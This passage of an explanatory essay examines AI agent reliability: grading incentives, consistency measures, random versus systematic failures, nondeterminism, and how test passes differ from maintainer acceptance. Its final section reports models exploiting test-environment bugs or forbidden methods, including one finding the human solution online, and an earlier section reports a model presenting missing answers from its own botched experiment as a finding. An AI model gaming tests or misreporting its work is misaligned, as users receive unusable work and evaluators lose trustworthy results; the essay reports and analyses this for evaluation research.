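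A bigger problem is that the overall score isn't independent of accuracy, although it was designed to be. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. A good part of that comes from how the score is calculated. Its predictability component is 1 minus the Brier score, which rewards accurate agents even when their confidence ratings carry no information. An agent that solves 81% of its tasks and gives every task a confidence rating of 81% scores 0.85. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had 81% accuracy on τ-bench and a discrimination score of 0.52, scored 0.82.

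A correlation doesn't refute the claim of a lag, because two quantities can rise together at different speeds. Comparing those speeds requires a common scale, such as the distance from a perfect score. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. The most accurate agent is about a quarter as far from perfect accuracy as the least accurate one, and about half as far from perfect reliability. By this measure, reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy but has not plateaued. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

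The study is therefore good evidence that progress in reliability is uneven, but weaker evidence for any particular rate of progress. It also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The most useful findings for a deployer come from the separate measures, which show that discrimination is poor in some of the best models and that the most accurate model can be less repeatable than a rival.

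### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

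Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Each knows the answers to 60 of them and could guess on the other 40, with a 25% chance of getting each one right.

| | Right | Wrong | Says "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Model that abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

The guessing model scores ten points higher, although 30 of its answers are false and its user can't tell which. A guess never loses points under this kind of grading, so the best strategy for a high score is to answer every question, however unsure the model is.

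The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and each of the 25% guesses loses two points on average. The guessing model's score drops from 70 to −20, while the other model keeps its 60. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties. Adding a separate test for hallucination would not help much, they argue, as long as all the others still reward guessing.

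Guessing also makes a model inconsistent. If the guesses are independent from run to run, the guessing model is right in all four runs on only 0.4% of the questions it doesn't know. Its pass^4 is therefore about 60%, the same as the abstaining model's. A benchmark that reported pass^4 would remove almost all of the reward for guessing without penalties, although it would still score a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

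The same argument applies to coding agents that developers grade with test suites. An agent that reports it could not fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix, so it may as well submit something. But this incentive does little to explain why a model fails a task it usually solves, since the model should attempt that task under any sensible grading. The incentive can also lead a well-calibrated agent to guess. The agent can submit a guess because only answers can earn points, then admit to low confidence when asked. The Princeton researchers asked agents for their confidence in this way.

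### What reinforcement learning does to pass@1 and pass@k

A more direct objection to the claim that training rewards peak performance is that the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models raises the chance of success on a single attempt, pass@1. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Peak performance would be pass@k for a large k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

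In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. Given enough attempts, the original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

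As a hypothetical example of the effect on reliability, a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time before training. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | nearly 100% | 0.2% |
| After training | 54% | 60% | 39% |

Yue and colleagues presented their result as a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to capability. But the training also made models succeed regularly on tasks where they had succeeded only occasionally, which helps anyone who needs the same task done correctly every time. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning in general favours peak performance over consistency.

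Their result may not hold for every kind of training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer and reported that the trained model solved some problems the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Pass@1 rose in both studies, so they disagree about capability but not about consistency.

A weaker version of the Princeton view, in which training rewards average success regardless of how the successes are spread over tasks, fits these findings better. Agents A and B from the earlier example both succeed 70% of the time, so they would earn the same average reward.

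As a model improves, training also produces fewer failures to learn from. DeepSeek's training method for R1 compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so a group in which every attempt succeeds teaches the model nothing. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no failure. At 99.9%, the figure is 98%. With each tenfold drop in the failure rate, it takes about ten times as many attempts to produce the same number of failures. This gives developers a reason to use their computing power on problems that the model still often gets wrong.

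### Training for consistency directly

A developer could instead reward a model only when all of several attempts succeed. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, a small increase in p raises the chance that all four of four attempts succeed by 4p³ times that increase, and the chance that at least one succeeds by 4(1 − p)³ times that increase.

| Success rate now | Effect on pass^4 | Effect on pass@4 |
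|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 0.004 |

Training for pass^4 would therefore concentrate on tasks that the model nearly always solves, and training for pass@4 on tasks that it hardly ever solves. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, adapted reinforcement learning to maximise pass@k, so that a model keeps exploring and makes progress on harder problems. Their method directly trains for peak performance, so it supports the Princeton complaint better than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

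If a model were rewarded only when all its attempts at a task succeed, it would learn almost nothing from tasks it seldom solves. A developer might use the ordinary reward first and switch to this one once the model succeeds most of the time. Rewarding the Princeton consistency score would be worse, because a model could get a perfect score by failing every time.

Developers can also train for predictability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT (2025) had models state a confidence q with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that score. If a model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The reward therefore encourages both accurate confidence and more right answers. The method improved calibration without reducing accuracy, which supports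 the view that this part of reliability improves when developers train for it.

Research has produced fewer results on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues still listed training agents directly for reliability as future work in the final version of their paper. In their essay, they suggested that an agent might try different strategies during development and then keep to one plan once deployed.

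## Whether failures are random or systematic

Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug. If it would fix the same bug on most other attempts, the failure is random, and running the agent again will probably work. If it would fail every time, the failure is systematic, and further attempts use more compute without fixing the bug. Similarly, voting among several attempts can correct occasional errors, but not an error that most attempts share. But an operator who knows which tasks a model systematically fails can avoid giving it those tasks.

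Most models fail both randomly and systematically. One way to measure the mix is to pick a failed attempt at random and estimate the chance that another attempt at the same task would succeed. That chance is 0% for agent A in the earlier example, which always fails the same three tasks, and 70% for agent B, which has a 70% chance of success on every task.

### Easy questions asked many times

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* to test models on tasks that people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four related versions. In one family, a prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another asks for the colours of the vowels in a phrase. Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times without tools. Under the strictest score, a model passes a family only if all 16 of its attempts across that family are correct.

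The table compares that score for five of the models with what it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Correct on one attempt (pass@1) | All 16, if failures were independent | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 11% | 56.8% |
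| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, the prediction is 0.978^16, or about 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Its failures must therefore cluster on a small number of prompts. Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, and only one distribution fits its published scores: it got 11 prompts wrong all six times, one wrong five times, and two wrong once each. If it fails a prompt, another attempt has only about a 4% chance of success, so retries would be almost useless for this model on these questions.

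Other models are less extreme. Averaged over all 18, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score on the strictest measure came from prompts a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes.

A prompt with a wrong answer key would also look like a systematic failure. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures of all 18 models, it flagged 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. That is too few to change the overall results, but two or three faulty prompts would make up a large share of Astra's 11.

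The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had made at least one model fail during development. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after prompt collection ended, so they weren't used to select prompts. The tasks aren't trivial for people. Human raters working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, typically in about a minute.

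### What more reasoning fixes

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less reasoning. These are the results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning tokens | 14 | 204 |
| At least one of four attempts correct (pass@4) | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| All four attempts correct (pass^4) | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| All 16 attempts correct across a family | 74.3% | 92.4% |

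Extra reasoning removed most of Astra's random failures but did not increase the number of prompts Astra solved at least once. The share of prompts that Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved on all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 71% to 89%, and the share it solved at least once in four (pass@4) rose from 86% to 95%, so reasoning also helped it with prompts that it had been failing consistently. Gemini 4 Neon used 12 times as many tokens and did not improve.

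More reasoning helps much more on some kinds of task than on others. Averaged over the 18 models, it raised the strictest score by 28.5 percentage points on prompts that require obeying unusual constraints, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily help a model that has misread a picture. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify all the wrong answers, and it labeled about 73% of them as errors of visual perception. This share partly reflects the choice of prompts, since 58% of them include an image.

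Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the top 12 had at least a 99.3% chance of getting one or more of the 16 attempts in a family right. But that test is very lenient, since a model passes by solving any one of four prompts, even if it can never solve the other three. Astra scored 100% despite never solving 11 of the prompts.

### Can an operator predict the failures?

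A failure that repeats on the same prompt may vanish when the prompt changes slightly. For the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families of four related prompts with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in its family. For example, a model may always miscount the keys in one photograph but always count them correctly in a similar one, so its failures will look random to a user who tries each photograph only once.

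This limits how well operators can work out where models will fail. Testing one example of each kind of task won't find most of the weak spots, and finding one doesn't show which other tasks to avoid. Knowing how hard people find a question doesn't help predict failures either, since the models did no better on original prompts that all four human raters had solved than on those that only three had solved.

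The weak spots are systematic in that different models often share them. In one family of four versions of a spatial reasoning problem, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined. A second model may therefore make the same error as the first.

Some failures follow recognisable patterns. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the usual version of a puzzle when the prompt had changed a crucial detail. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents at work and found four patterns that recurred across models. Agents guessed how a database was organised instead of looking, replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative, were misled by irrelevant data, and made execution errors such as malformed tool calls when a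 task became demanding. An operator can act on such patterns without knowing which attempt will go wrong, for example by requiring an agent to inspect a database before it writes a query.

### The mix on longer tasks

A larger share of failures are random on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. As described earlier, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved about a third and sometimes solved the rest. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would instead have had mixed results on 97% of them after six runs.

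Taken at face value, these records suggest that retries with a perfect checker would raise GPT-5's success rate on these tasks from about half to two thirds, and that a second try after a failed run would succeed at most one time in six. The gain from many retries could be larger, since six runs are too few to distinguish tasks the model rarely solves from tasks it can't solve.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar mix on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The study ran three open models ten times on every task with each combination of two scaffolds and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table shows two of the paper's results beside those of GPT-5 and Astra. The rows are only roughly comparable, because more attempts make mixed results more likely.

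| Model and tasks | Attempts | All succeed | Mixed | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, *Humanity's First Exam* | 4 | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| GPT-5, METR tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | 6 | about a third | about a third | about a third |

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that in 22.5% of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of realistic tasks involving tools, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Random and systematic failures are thus both common in agents, and neither retrying nor avoiding known weak spots would be enough alone.

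### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how the mix changes as models improve and tasks get longer. Their motive was to learn whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, as in an industrial accident. They used a standard idea from statistics, which divides error into bias, meaning how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance, meaning how much its behaviour differs between attempts:

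error = bias² + variance

Take a software test that a model's code passes with probability p, and score a pass as 0 and a failure as 1. Then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They calculate it by summing variance over all tasks and dividing by the summed error. For pass/fail results, where p is the model's chance of success on a task, this is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by the sum of (1 − p), which equals the chance that the model would succeed if it retried a randomly chosen failure. They applied this kind of calculation to individual software tests in SWE-bench. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities the model gave each option.

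The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. These questions were also harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the increase. A lower success rate would normally reduce variance's share of the error, since a model that never succeeds has no variance.

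To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a higher share of variance, although average accuracy was similar in both. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign of the model's uncertainty rather than the cause of its inconsistency. This would explain how extra reasoning can make models more consistent on *Humanity's First Exam* even though long attempts are less consistent here.

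Results for larger models were mixed. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, random errors made up a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, because bias fell faster than variance. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, bias again fell faster than variance.

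When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to science questions, the random part of the error (variance) fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic part (bias) did not change. Averaging ten answers would therefore cut variance by 90%. They note that averaging is usually impractical for agents acting in the world, which can't reset everything and try again.

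In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure does not reflect how much error there is. A nearly perfect model may get a very high incoherence score because its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. The arithmetic above supports this. On a single test, the share of error from variance is p, so a model that passes 99% of the time scores 99%. RobertM also points out that in another model family, Gemma 3, the share fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

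Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied in the comments on the post that they had meant to study what kind of errors remain, not how many. He agreed that the relationship with model size is complex but called the relationship with task length "extremely robust".

That relationship also has more than one explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer choices than a short one. If so, the questions themselves would make answers vary more on longer attempts, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines several kinds of inconsistency with different causes and remedies. The correlation is still useful, because an unusually long attempt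 gives an operator some reason to run the task again. But it comes from 2025 models and doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes random failures.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time, but the Princeton researchers found that the answers often differ.

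Running a language model involves many long sums, and the order of addition can change their results because computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that a model's output for the same prompt can vary mainly because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. When a batch is small, the software may split each sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first.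 Many engineers instead attribute the variation to parallel processors finishing their share of a sum in an unpredictable order. The paper argues that this is not the main cause, because the usual software for running language models adds numbers in a fixed order for any given set of requests.

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

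Making a model give the same answer every time it sees a prompt makes its failures easier to reproduce and study, but doesn't make it more reliable. A model that fails a task 30% of the time would then either always succeed or always fail at it, and a slight change of wording could switch the outcome. Lowering the temperature can also make a model worse. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found that overall scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings.

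### How a small difference redirects a long run

Once two runs differ by a token, each continues from different text, so the difference can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. DeepSWE-preview's runs typically diverged at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

In one case, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

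This case shows that a trivial difference can come before a failure, but not how often such a difference decides the outcome. Almost all runs diverge early, yet Devstral-2 solved about half of the tasks in all five attempts, reaching correct solutions by many different paths. *Capable but Unreliable* describes a more gradual process, in which wrong tool choices accumulate and move a run away from the path that successful runs usually take. If that is right, an agent or its operator may have time to notice the drift and correct it.

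An agent's average score can hide how much individual results vary. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared a coding model working alone with the same model working with a simulated user who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts therefore had identical conditions, at temperature zero, yet 11.5% of 980 web development tasks passed on one first attempt and failed on the other. Overall scores can be much steadier. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 in its overall score across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8. These figures don't show whether Fable 5 succeeded at the same tasks each time.

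Random variation can be useful when someone can choose among the results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The scores of identical runs typically varied more than the averages of the six combinations did, so comparing two combinations on three runs each often ranked the weaker one first. But keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program. Before choosing, they had to discard runs that broke the rules on using data, because these included the seven highest scores.

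## Whether passing tests means the work is usable

In most of the coding results so far, a task counts as solved when the finished program passes a set of tests. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes go into its code, usually want more than that. Some of the work that users find unreliable may therefore be failing requirements that the benchmarks didn't check.

### How tests score a change

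Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the programmer's change, but not the tests that go with that change. When the agent finishes, the grading software runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the programmer's change and passed after it, so it checks for the requested behaviour. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks that the agent hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

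This kind of grading is fast and applies the same standard to every model, but it covers only behaviour that someone wrote a test for. A change can pass even if it rewrites unrelated files, copies code that already exists elsewhere in the project, or leaves the documentation out of date. It can also break project conventions that regular contributors know but that aren't in the issue.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) includes an example from stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several. The human author wrote 26 tests for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version checked the type of all three inputs, which the human version did not. It also added one to a count and then checked whether the count was zero, which can never be true. This useless check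 doesn't affect the output, so no test of the output would reveal it, but the next programmer to read the code has to work out why it is there.

A model may also pass because it remembers the solution, since the issues in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public and may have been in its training data. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that this contamination and problems with the tests' design limit the benchmark's value for measuring leading models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

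METR's time-horizon tasks also rely on automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Besides being scored automatically, the tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources, seldom penalize a single mistake, and have environments that change only when the agent acts. METR also rated tasks of a minute or longer on 16 signs of messiness. No model tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and Kwa and colleagues found no evidence that progress was slower on the messier tasks.

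### What maintainers accept

In a 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a basic scaffold, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The model passed the human authors' tests on 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without further changes.

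| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for those in the first row, the faults were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed. Passing was therefore a poor guide to whether the agent had met the project's other requirements. METR estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the whole task.

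The agent programmed about as well as its time horizon would suggest. With a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 1, METR's logistic curve predicts a success rate of about 43% on a 1.3-hour task, close to the 38% that passed. The core logic of these issues was evidently no harder than that of METR's benchmark tasks, and the difference came from the projects' other requirements.

Four passing changes are a very small sample. Even if half of all such changes were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about one time in 16. Both projects are also mature, with stricter standards than most software has to meet, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

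METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on this by having four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project.) The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests.

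METR also included 47 of the original human changes, all of which had already gone into the projects. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose work the maintainers accepted as often as human work would score 100%.

The five models' success rates averaged 35 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The adjustment narrowed the gap to 24 points. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The two gaps imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

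The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because the adjustment depends on only 47 human changes. Sampling error alone means the true human acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 17 and 30 points.

The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the issues and found only one issue where this had happened.

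Maintainers rejected many changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They found that others didn't solve the problem or broke something else, although every test had passed. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes fell short on code quality, so maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

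It is unclear whether the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is growing. The test score rose about 10 points a year faster, but when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, so it does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the acceptance rates don't describe current models.

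### Epoch's test of its own work

Newer models still fall short when people grade their work by a professional standard. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

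Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean Epoch is 65% of the way to being automated, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for changes if it had come from an employee.

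In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks evidently don't measure something on which the two models differ.

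A model can meet most of the requirements of every task without completing a single task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time, and would need about a 97% chance on each to meet them all half the time. This is the same p^n formula that applies to steps, with n as the number of requirements. Real requirements aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can violate several at once, but the calculation shows why a score of 82% may be far from usable work.

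The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgment. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a results file would have passed this work despite its wrong conclusion. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

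Hong found similar weaknesses in November. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder to use a model to judge whether a task is finished.

Epoch's results come from one employer and a small set of tasks. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the poor results then describe only the remaining tasks, not all of Epoch's work.

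### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something closer to daily use by estimating how often agents completed tasks from OpenAI's own researchers without anyone stepping in. The table takes its figures for tasks of two to four hours from *Research acceleration* and its figures for longer tasks from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

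| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

Longer tasks were harder, but not by as much as Ord's half-life model predicts. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which would cut it from 46% to 21%, but the October figure for the longer tasks was 35%. Researchers choose what to delegate, though, and may hand over a long task only when it seems to suit an agent, so this isn't a clean test of the model.

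The Rundown AI points out that the mix of delegated tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. For example, if agents can complete 70% of one kind of task and 10% of another, increasing the easier kind from 22% to 60% of delegated tasks would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%, even if the agents did not improve.

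An agent can finish a task without help and still produce work that is worse than a researcher's own. People OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". But the figures may also understate how useful the agents were, because a task that needed some human help doesn't count as a success here even if the agent did most of the work.

### When a model exploits the test

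A model can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. With the scaffold it used, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

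The measured success rate depends on how testers count attempts that pass by exploiting the test. Suppose a model properly solves three of ten tasks, fails four, and passes the other three by exploiting the test. Its success rate is 60% if testers count the exploits as successes and 30% if they count them as failures.

| Treatment of the exploited tests | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
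| Count them as failures | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Leave them out | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Count them as successes | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The effect on a time horizon can be much larger, because changing a few results on the longest tasks can shift the fitted curve a lot. These are METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of the exploited tests | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
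| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR usually counts such attempts as failures. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

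Each treatment makes a different assumption about how the model would have done if it couldn't have exploited the test. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would never have solved those tasks, so the result may understate its capability. Leaving the attempts out assumes it would have solved those tasks as often as it solved the others, which is too generous if models mostly exploit tests they can't otherwise pass. Counting the attempts as successes assumes it would have solved all of those tasks.

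A measure of reliability should count test exploits as failures, because a user who asked for a working program didn't get one, even if the model could have written it. But any exploits that reviewers miss are still counted as successes, so a model that hides its exploits well will look more reliable than one that uses them openly.

METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model does this. The rate depends on what the model can access, too. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't see the tests, but in several runs it found the original human solution on GitHub, and METR left those runs out.

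Exploits cause a related problem in training, because reinforcement learning encourages any behaviour that passes an automatic check. In the same study, METR warned that optimising for such scores could increase this behaviour without a matching gain in useful work.

### How much of the gap lies outside the tests

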